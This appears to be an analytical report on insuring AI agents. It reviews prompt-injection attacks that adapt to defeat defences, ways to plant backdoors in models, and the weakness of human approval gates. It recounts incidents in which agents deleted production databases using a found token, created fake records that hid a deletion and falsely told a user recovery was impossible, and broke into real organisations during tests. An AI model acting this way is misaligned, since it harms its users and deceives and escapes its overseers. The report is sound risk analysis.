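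These rates depend on who attacks and what they know. A few skilled participants accounted for a large share of the results. All participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A thief writing to the shop would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on what single-message attacks can achieve, not as real-world frequencies. The models also date from 2025, and the organisers had switched off extended reasoning in most of them, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how an agent the shop might deploy now would behave.

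*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports similar results from an earlier, larger competition. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and produced more than 62,000 policy violations across 22 models. With a selected subset of the attacks, the success rate against most models came close to 100% within ten queries.

Defences that look strong against a fixed list of attacks often do much worse once the attacker can respond to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used search programs and people to revise attacks after seeing how each defence responded. The revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.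 Two prompt-based defences were Spotlighting, which marks text so that the model can tell trusted material from untrusted, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Two studies from 2026 found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* averaged the results of the most successful attack of each type on each defence. *AutoDojo* automatically generated new attacks and tried them on defences including DRIFT.

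| Study | What the attackers faced | Success with fixed attacks | Success with adapted or newly generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* | Average over several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| *AutoDojo* | DRIFT on GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
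| *AutoDojo* | DRIFT on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| *AutoDojo* | DRIFT on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The rows aren't comparable because the models, defences and attackers' budgets differ. Nasr and colleagues chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. AutoDojo required every new attack to differ from the known ones, and against some weak defences its attacks did worse than the fixed list. In all the studies, a low rate against a fixed list overstated the protection, and nobody could have worked out from the list by how much.

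The last row also shows that a defence can get credit for the model's own resistance to attack. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so anything the testers added would have appeared to work. An underwriter who reads that a filter keeps attacks below 1% should ask what the rate was without it.

A failed attack is also weak evidence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist prompt injection, tested its own defence and others with published attack software. In most set-ups the software never achieved a first success, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper concluded that a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited its claims to fixed attacks. Few vendors are so careful. A buyer who receives a red-team report that lists no successful attacks can at least ask whether the same testers,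 with the same budget, have broken a similar agent.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared defences that depend on the model with one that doesn't. The attacker was an AI agent that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to make a model give away secrets. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which examined each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The formula from the refund example can't be used to turn this result into a bound of 0.02%, because the attacks were not a random sample. The better reason to trust the check is that nothing the model writes can switch it off, although it can only block secrets it recognises.

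One customer probably wouldn't go to this trouble for a $90 refund, but software can now do the revising, and an attack that works on one shop may work on many. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Unlike the competition's organisers, who wanted people to keep trying, the shop can block an account after a few suspicious emails.

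### Behaviour that no amount of querying would reveal

Someone who trains a model can do more than the attackers in these experiments, who had to work with the model as they found it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can build in a backdoor (a hidden way to change the model's output) that a customer cannot practically find by querying the model.

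In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the company has built the model to approve any application in which a few unimportant digits, such as the last ones in the amount requested, follow a secret pattern. The company can then sell applicants a service that "cleans" their profiles by changing those digits to fit the pattern.

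The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trick works roughly like this:

1. The trainer adds a hidden check to an ordinary model. It examines whether small details of the input form a valid signature.
2. If they don't, the model gives its ordinary answer.
3. If they do, the model gives the answer that the trainer wants.

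To find the backdoor by testing, the bank would have to produce a valid signature without the key. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible with any realistic amount of computing, and the proof depends on that belief being right. Even three trillion test applications would show no sign of the backdoor. If the bank got hold of some doctored applications, it still couldn't make a new one.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, for certain simple kinds of model, a trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers that training starts from. If some other mathematical problems are as hard as experts think, even a customer with all of the model's weights and training data has no efficient way to tell it from an honestly trained one.

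These results show what a dishonest trainer could do, but they are not evidence that any supplier has done it. The result for full access covers simple models, which are very different from the language models inside agents. The signature trick applies to far more models, but it is guaranteed to stay hidden only if people can't do more than send queries. Somebody who can inspect the model's insides might find the extra check. Most importantly, a backdoor of this kind has to be built on purpose. The refund agent's ordinary mistakes happen on routine emails, and ordinary tests find them at the rates worked out above.

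The result about queries is still the relevant one for a shop that rents its model, because the shop and its auditor can only query the model. The tests can't rule out a planted backdoor, so the shop has to rely on its supplier's honesty or on limits that hold whatever the model does. For example, the $100 cap would still apply if a backdoor made the model approve every refund.

Many of the backdoors people fear would enter instead through poisoned training data, where the theory is more encouraging. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on some of its training examples. The model has to learn the secret trigger from those examples. If the model can learn it, so can a defender who has the same number of labelled examples and full access to the model. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger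 that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. Both did no better than chance when the secret made the trigger as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem.

The defender's need for examples is a serious limit. Kaneko acknowledges that full access to a model does not supply them, and that an attacker can make triggers rare. In practice, the examples come from red-team tests or from investigating a past attack. The method would therefore help an investigator find out what a backdoor responds to, but it would do little for an auditor with a test account who wants to know whether one exists.

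### Test scores in place of claims

Because insurers have so few claims on agents, Trout and colleagues propose using test scores as "quasi-actuarial data". Their formula for the premium is schematic:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is how often one happens per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The adjustments cover the system's design, the industry it works in and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once. Severity would come from past incidents and red-team tests. Probability would come from performance evaluations, which test how a particular system behaves under the conditions it will face.

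They give two main reasons for preferring such tests to tables of past losses. A test is run on the system the insurer is about to cover, while a table averages over many systems that may share a model but have very different safeguards. The test is also run on the current version, while past losses may come from models that nobody uses any more. They also cite nuclear power as a precedent, saying that insurers priced the risk remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data. The comparison is limited because, by their own estimate, the cycle of building a technology, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for agents.

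The refund agent is a case where the proposal works. Suppose it makes three wrongful refunds in 5,000 representative tests, a rate of 0.06%. With 100,000 conversations a year and an average refund of $80, the expected annual loss is $4,800. If the adjustments cancel out and the profit margin is 20%, the premium is $6,000. But this estimate is imprecise because it rests on only three failures. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.012% to 0.175%, so the premium could reasonably be anything from about $1,200 to $17,500. If the testers found 30 failures in 50,000 runs, the range would narrow to between $4,000 and $8,600. An insurer could set a premium using that range, and running the tests would take far less time than waiting for claims.

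But a shop can cover $4,800 of wrongful refunds itself, and it buys insurance for losses it can't afford. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking the customer database in each conversation, and a leak would cost $500,000. Over 100,000 conversations, the expected loss is $50,000, about ten times the loss from refunds. The 5,000 tests have only a 0.5% chance of including a leak, so they would give the insurer a decent estimate of the losses from refunds but almost no information about the larger expected loss from leaks.

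Trout and colleagues would use red-team tests here to find the worst that an agent can be made to do. They argue that a system that resists sustained pressure is less likely to cause extreme losses. If the red team gets the database out, the insurer learns that a large loss is possible and roughly how large, but a failed attempt is less informative because the experiments with adapted attacks suggest that a more persistent red team might succeed. The evidence better supports another of their recommendations, to charge less for designs such as CaMeL, whose guarantees don't depend on spotting an attack, than for defences that do.

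Attack tests can estimate how often attacks succeed, but the chance of a loss also depends on how many are attempted. At a success rate of 0.5%, a shop that receives ten attempts a year should expect one success every 20 years, and a shop that receives 10,000 should expect 50 a year. An insurer can tell which of these shops it is covering only from records of real attacks.

Once premiums depend on scores, applicants will also have a reason to game them. Rabanser and colleagues warn that this could happen with their own measures. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers reward policyholders who share summary scores, but a company could then choose which ones to share. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.06% has a 5% chance of getting through 5,000 tests without a failure. If the company repeats the 5,000 tests 20 times, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one run without a failure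 to report to the insurer. The insurer should order the tests itself or see the results of every attempt.

Trout and colleagues leave open whether higher test scores go with fewer losses. They expect insurers to learn which tests best predict claims through frequent, labour-intensive audits early on. They don't compare scores with losses directly, but they do report trends from 2023 to 2025. Scores on published safety tests improved, while an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year and an index of use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions. Users were also gaining experience over the same period, so the trends can't show that agents with better scores have fewer incidents.

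Tests might rank agents correctly even if the measured failure rates are wrong. An insurer that gives two applicants' agents the same tests and sees 10 failures from one and 40 from the other has some reason to charge the second applicant more. For prompt injection, even the ranking is doubtful. In the study of defences on Qwen3-4B, some that did best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adapted ones.

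A shop and its insurer could check the test scores without waiting years for claims. Suppose the tests predict 60 wrongful refunds a year, and the agent pays 10,000 refunds in that time. Staff who review 2,000 of them at random should find about 12 that were wrong. If they find 48, the tests understated the rate by a factor of four, and the insurer has reason to distrust similar tests at other shops. The review could also miss some wrongful refunds, because staff have only the shop's records to go on, whereas a tester knows that the customer's story is made up.

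## Surveys and records of agents in use

An underwriter who can't wait for the shop to review a year of refunds can look at existing evidence about agents that other companies sell and use. This evidence comes from developers' public documents, records of how people supervise agents, and surveys of insurers and businesses.

### What developers publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, catalogued 30 agents that were on the market at the end of 2025. They searched with the help of language models, found 95 candidates and kept those that met these criteria:

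- **Agency:** the agent can work with little oversight, pursue broad goals, act through tools and handle vaguely worded tasks.
- **Impact:** the agent is popular (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to one of several groups of leading AI companies.
- **Practicality:** anyone can get the agent, set it up without being a software engineer, and use it for general purposes.

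Twelve of the 30 are chat assistants with tools, five operate a web browser or a whole device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The refund agent wouldn't qualify because it does only one job, but the platform the shop built it on might.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations. They didn't test the agents. A second person reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

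| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results published | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Third-party testing documented | 3 |
| Safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Runs autonomously with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Documented sandbox (an isolated space to run in) | 9 |
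| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice at the usage limit | 12 |
| No security or compliance standard documented | 5 |

Developers report compliance with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 much more often than they publish results about how their agents behave. HubSpot, for example, has a SOC 2 report for its agent platform and says an outside firm tried to break into the platform, but it doesn't give the test's method or results.

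The gaps are concentrated in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of the 240 entries (56%) were blank. By subtraction, 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%) were blank. The companies document other aspects of their products quite thoroughly, so a general reluctance to publish documentation can't explain why they publish so little about safety.

### What a blank entry means

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist. The 25 agents without published safety results may therefore include some that their developers tested carefully in private. Companies often share such results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, as they do with SOC 2 reports. An insurer can ask to see them, and if the supplier has none to show, that is a much worse sign than "None found" in a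 public index.

A full entry doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, but both it and ChatGPT were among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Security researchers tend to examine popular products most closely, so the number of known problems is no better a measure of the agents' relative safety than the number of published documents. If an underwriter offered a discount for detailed safety reports, it would mostly go to customers of a few large AI companies.

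An underwriter may learn little from knowing that a control is documented. The entries on stopping an agent list twenty agents with a documented way to pause or stop them, but some business platforms only let users stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If the shop ran its refund agent and a delivery-tracking agent on such a platform, staff who suspected wrongful refunds would have to shut down both, so they might well wait until they were sure.

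The Index also records the most capable version of an agent that a customer could readily set up, but a particular customer's setup may be quite different. Seven of the 13 business platforms describe guardrails that customers can add but do not mention sandboxing. HubSpot requires a person to approve actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. The underwriter can learn from the Index that these options exist, but only the shop's configuration shows which ones it chose.

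### How often people say yes

Many businesses respond to doubts about an agent by saying that a person approves its actions. Usage records are better evidence about this approval than product documents, because they show how people use the chance to refuse. Most of the records concern coding agents, and several of the main figures come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled about a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. It estimated that 73% of the actions had a human in the loop in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions from what it could see in the traffic, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Some customers may have had a person review the work later,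 outside Anthropic's view. Agents that take many small steps also count for more in the sample, so the share of agents with a human in the loop may differ from 73%.

These averages are not very reassuring for the shop, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions and customer service for only a few per cent. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the refund agent does this in almost every case. The share of actions with some form of human involvement also fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex ones.

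As users of Claude Code gained experience, they more often let the agent run without any approvals. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and argues that this can be effective oversight.

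That is plausible for a programmer who has the agent's work on the screen and can usually undo a bad change. It is less convincing for the refund agent, which may answer emails at three in the morning, because a manager who interrupts it at nine is too late to stop the refunds it has already sent.

### Whether people notice a bad request

Users approve 97% of the permission requests that Claude Code shows them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if that share of the requests were harmless. To measure attention, someone has to insert a request that the user should refuse.

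Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command while working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

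The fall from 17% to 5% may not all be due to fatigue. Testers who clicked through requests quickly could have reached 50 sooner, so the later figure may include more people who were careless from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful, but people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder than normal.

The study also supported Anthropic's commercial decision to make "auto mode" the default for many customers. Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a trained classifier, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

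In the study, adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if they had caught the same share of the classifier's misses as they did of all the commands. An underwriter who gives separate credit for an approval gate and for a filter may therefore be counting much of the same protection twice.

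Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But Anthropic took these sessions from a group that its safety system had already flagged, so the figures don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Because users chose the mode themselves, some of the difference may also come from the kind of work they did in each mode.

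Researchers with no stated tie to Anthropic have found a similar change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The submissions did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell.

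Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. I find that argument weaker than the experiment. Reviewers often comment to point out faults, so if the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would also approve more of it and comment less. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the period. Their study shows that reviewers became easier to satisfy, but it doesn't show that they let more bad code through.

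What people are asked to approve also matters. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. This doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, since a plan is a natural point to disagree about what the agent should do. Still, a few substantial decisions probably get more attention than many small ones. The shop would do better to have its manager examine ten large refunds a day, with the customer's email and order history attached, than click through 200 small ones.

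### What to ask about the human in the loop

A checklist line reading "human in the loop" could be true of a manager who examines ten refunds a day and of one who approves 200 without reading them. Since the logs don't show whether anyone read a request, an underwriter who wants to tell these managers apart can ask:

- which actions wait for approval, and what share of the agent's work they make up
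- how many requests each person handles in a day
- how often people refuse, and whether that changes over the year
- whether staff can approve a whole category of actions in advance
- how many deliberately bad requests they catch

The question about advance approval matters because people often use it to avoid being asked again. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A company could truthfully say that its coding agent asks for permission even though most of its programmers have told the agent not to.

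The shop can answer the question about bad requests by copying Anthropic's method. Over a year, it could add 50 fake refund claims to the manager's queue, each with a fault that a careful reader would notice, and set the payment service to cancel any that the manager approves. If the manager catches 40, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%, which is imprecise but far more informative than a tick.

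Suppose the shop receives 100 false claims above $100 in a year, averaging $200 each. A manager who catches 80% of them lets through $4,000 in false claims, while one who catches 5%, like the testers late in their sessions, lets through $19,000. The 5% comes from people judging computer commands. A manager may be much better at recognising a suspicious story about a lamp, but the shop would have to test this to find out.

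### What underwriters believe about their customers

*LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (Lloyd's Market Association, 2026) reports a survey of insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The association, their trade body, collected 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters. Respondents chose from 65 possible AI losses and answered questions about how likely and how large each one might be.

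In 45% of responses, underwriters rated their policyholders' risk management adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases. In another 37%, they rated it adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and in 18%, inadequate.

Trout and colleagues use this survey to argue that insurers underestimate agents. They contrast the "nearly 50%" of underwriters who see adequate risk management with the one in five businesses that report a mature model for governing autonomous agents, a figure from a January 2026 report by the consulting firm Deloitte. Counting both kinds of "adequate" would raise the underwriters' share to 82% and widen the gap. But the two figures are hard to compare. The Lloyd's survey covered AI of every kind, including self-driving cars, while the Deloitte figure concerns agents, and a business can manage an AI tool adequately without having a mature system for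 governing agents.

Companies that don't use agents have little reason to govern them, so Deloitte's figure of one in five companies with mature governance may understate the share among those that do. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% said they were at least experimenting with agents. If Deloitte surveyed a similar mix, and only companies with agents could report mature governance, the share among those companies would be about one in three. Trout and colleagues give neither Deloitte's sample nor its definition of "mature" in their comparison, so this estimate is too uncertain for an underwriter to base a price on.

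The Lloyd's survey contains better evidence of overconfidence. One scenario was about professional indemnity insurance, which covers firms such as accountants and lawyers when they give clients bad advice. A third of the respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether policyholders tested their AI adequately, yet 89% rated policyholders' risk management as adequate and 11% as inadequate. The percentages imply that 18 or 19 people answered. If the same people answered both questions, at least four of them didn't know whether policyholders tested their AI adequately but rated the risk management as adequate. Of the respondents, 58% thought a loss in this scenario might reach the full limit of the policy.

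The sample is too small for these percentages to represent the market. The respondents also chose which scenarios to answer, and many said the questions were difficult. Lloyd's Market Association states that the survey collected opinions, unsupported by claims or data on risk management. It therefore shows that some underwriters were confident in mid-2025, but not whether their confidence was justified.

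The association's explanation for the difficulty is more useful to an insurer than any of the percentages. It reports that insurers are remote from their customers' use of AI and collect little information about it during underwriting. They often can't tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business. The Lloyd's Market Association's later *LMA Survey on AI Risk Management* (2026) found that the insurers had made significant progress in governing their own AI, but it didn't examine their policyholders. Before asking the shop about approval gates or test scores, an insurer needs to ask on its form whether the shop uses an agent and what that agent can do without a person.

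## Incidents and what a checklist would have caught

An underwriter who knows little about how customers use their agents can still study the losses that have become public. Four questions help to compare them:

1. Which control did the organisation rely on?
2. Was it configured or learned?
3. Could an outsider have checked it beforehand?
4. Would a passed check have prevented the loss?

The answers depend on what actually happened, and the main source for an agent incident is often somebody with a stake in the story.

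### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live database its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on social media the next day.

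According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. A credential didn't match, and the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It looked for an access token and found one, in a file unrelated to its task, that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. The agent used the token to send a single request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the request deleted them too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

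The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the central facts but disagrees with Crane about the tokens and the backups:

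| Point | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| What the token gave access to | Every operation, with no warning when he created it | The whole account, the widest access available |
| Narrower tokens | Customers had asked for them for years without success | They existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| The deletion | One request, no confirmation | Immediate, with no way to undo it |
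| The backups | Deleted with the volume | Only looked unavailable; Railway also kept off-site copies |

Crane wrote his post before anyone had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive later confirmed that his team restored it within 30 minutes of contacting Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, so PocketOS had about two days of disruption rather than a permanent loss of three months of bookings. An insurer relying on the first post would have greatly overestimated the loss.

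Crane is still the only source for the nature of the task, the original purpose of the token, the nine-second figure, the effect on his customers and the agent's written explanation, which he quotes. Railway agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database.

The content of the agent's instructions is less certain. Leung and colleagues report that the instructions included an order not to touch production. Crane quotes two other rules, one against guessing and one against running destructive commands in git (a tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user asks for them. He also mentions further safety rules in the project's configuration. These may have included an order about production, but his post doesn't quote one.

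Such an order might not have helped. The agent's explanation was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, it could have broken an order to leave production alone while trying to follow it. But a model can produce a plausible explanation of its conduct whether or not it is true, so this is weak evidence of why the agent acted.

### What a check at PocketOS would have found

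PocketOS relied on its instructions to the agent, the supposed limits of the token, and backups. An outsider could have read the instructions and confirmed that they were in force. The instructions would have passed that check, and the agent would still have deleted the database, because they were a learned control and nothing outside the model enforced them.

The token's limits were a configured control that PocketOS wrongly believed it had. An outsider could have tested the token in minutes by trying to delete an empty volume with it. Learning that the token mattered would have been harder. Nobody had given it to the agent, so PocketOS would probably have left it off a list of the agent's credentials. To find it, the outsider would have had to search every file the agent could open for working keys and then test what each one allowed.

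Even a narrower token might have left the database exposed. Abdelwahab describes tokens restricted to one workspace, project or environment, and a separate login route that gives outside apps more specific permissions. He doesn't describe an ordinary token that can only manage domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token restricted to that service could still have deleted its database. An auditor could then have ticked "scoped credentials" and missed the problem.

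Two other checks could have falsely reassured an auditor. A review of the agent's tool allowlist would probably have found nothing wrong, because a coding agent normally needs a command line, and that was enough to send the deletion request. An auditor who tested deletion through Railway's dashboard would have found that the user had 48 hours to undo it. But the agent used the programming interface (API), which had no undo period at the time. Railway has since added one.

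PocketOS would probably have answered "yes" to a question about backups too. Railway called these copies backups, and a test restore could have worked for as long as the volume existed. A better question would have been whether any single key could destroy both the data and the backups. The answer would have been easy to check, since Crane says Railway warned in its own documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Leung and colleagues, insurers commonly require isolated backups as a condition of cyber cover, so a company in this position might not be covered for the loss. Isolated backups would have let PocketOS restore its data without waiting for Railway, although they would not have stopped the deletion.

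The refund agent could fail in the same way if an engineer left an administrator's key in a settings file on the same server. The shop could truthfully answer that the agent has a restricted key, and the agent could still delete the order database.

Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected". An applicant who believed this would fill in an insurance proposal form honestly but incorrectly, and the insurer could not later accuse them of lying.

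### Replit and the code freeze

Leung and colleagues also summarise public reports of a July 2025 incident involving Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr. He was using an agent from Replit, an online coding platform, to build software during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent reportedly deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It also created about 4,000 fictional user records, which apparently hid the deletion, and wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

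The freeze was an instruction, so it was a learned control. An outsider with a test account could have asked the agent to change a harmless record in the live database during a freeze. If the platform had blocked the change whatever the agent tried, the freeze would have been a configured control and would have prevented the deletion. If the agent itself had declined, the outsider would have learned only that it declined that time. Leung and colleagues gave this case and PocketOS the lowest score for enforced limits.

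The false statement about recovery was a separate failure that a limit on database access would not have prevented. If a user believes such a statement, a temporary loss can become permanent. Staff who have rehearsed restoring their company's data already know that recovery works and don't need to ask the agent. They should also check the content of the records, because the invented users could have hidden this deletion from a monitor that only raised an alarm when a table was empty.

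Lemkin's loss and Crane's have the same basic remedy. Agents that write code should work on a copy of the data and have no access to credentials for the live system. Programmers applied this rule to human colleagues long before agents existed, and an auditor can check whether it is followed without knowing anything about the model.

### The Air Canada chatbot

Such a rule would not have helped Air Canada. Its website chatbot told a customer that he could book a flight and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before booking. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded the customer CAD 812.02, made up of CAD 650.88 for the difference in fare plus interest and fees. Unlike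 with the two deletions, an independent body examined the facts and ruled on them.

The chatbot only answered questions, so it was not an agent in the full sense, but an agent that writes to customers can cause the same loss. The chatbot did not exceed its permissions, so scoped credentials, a payment cap, network isolation and tested backups would not have prevented the wrong answer.

Air Canada had a correct written policy, and an outsider could have confirmed that it existed. But the chatbot's answers depended on learned behaviour, so the outsider could only have sampled them to see whether they matched the policy. In 50 questions about bereavement fares, the outsider would have had a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer if the chatbot was wrong 10% of the time, but only about a 39% chance if it was wrong 1% of the time. Nobody outside the airline can say which rate is closer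 to the real one, because the public decision, according to Leung and colleagues, doesn't show that Air Canada produced records of the chatbot's instructions, model or sources.

The tester would also have had to think of asking about bereavement fares. An airline has rules on pets, prams, missed connections and many other subjects, so these fares might not have been a priority. Passing a test on baggage would have been no evidence that the answers on bereavement fares were right.

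Leung and colleagues suggest restricting the chatbot to the text of the official policy, or having it pass the customer to a person when its confidence is low. Restricting the text is closer to a configured control. If ordinary code copies the paragraph from the policy page, an auditor can confirm that the wording always matches the policy. The chatbot could still choose the wrong paragraph, but the customer would see the actual rule. Passing the customer to a person depends on how well the model estimates when it is likely to be wrong, which is again learned behaviour.

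The award was only about CAD 650, but if the same error had cost 1,000 customers that amount each, the losses would have totaled about CAD 650,000.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Network isolation is one of the easiest controls to check, since someone inside the network can try to reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its models' hacking skills, run with an outside partner, Irregular, against fictional targets. Both companies believed the test environment was closed, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. In six test runs, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

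These incidents happened in tests meant to measure what the models could do, so the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its public products. A shop's refund agent is therefore much less likely to attack a real company than these incidents might suggest, but the shop could still have an open connection that everyone believes is closed.

An auditor relying on the documents would have wrongly concluded that the model had no internet access, because the instructions for each test said so. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access "was unintentionally made available". A test connection from inside each environment would probably have exposed the error. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

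Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. The office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions either.

The first review also missed a set of test records. Anthropic later searched them and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it disclosed on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Because a company's search can miss incidents, an auditor who asks whether it has had any should also ask how it looked for them.

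In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it revised this assessment, saying the models had also been reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most runs when Anthropic repeated parts of that test. This learned control was therefore too unreliable to replace the missing configured one. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

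A passed check would have prevented these losses if it had covered every environment and stayed up to date. The simplest way to ensure this is to automate the check. Before each run, the test software can try to connect to an outside address and block the run if the connection succeeds. An outsider could then verify the rule and a sample of its records instead of inspecting thousands of environments.

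The open connection also affected more than one customer. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. An underwriter who insured all three developers would have had three losses linked to one supplier. Each developer could have had excellent controls on its own premises and still have depended on a setting at Irregular.

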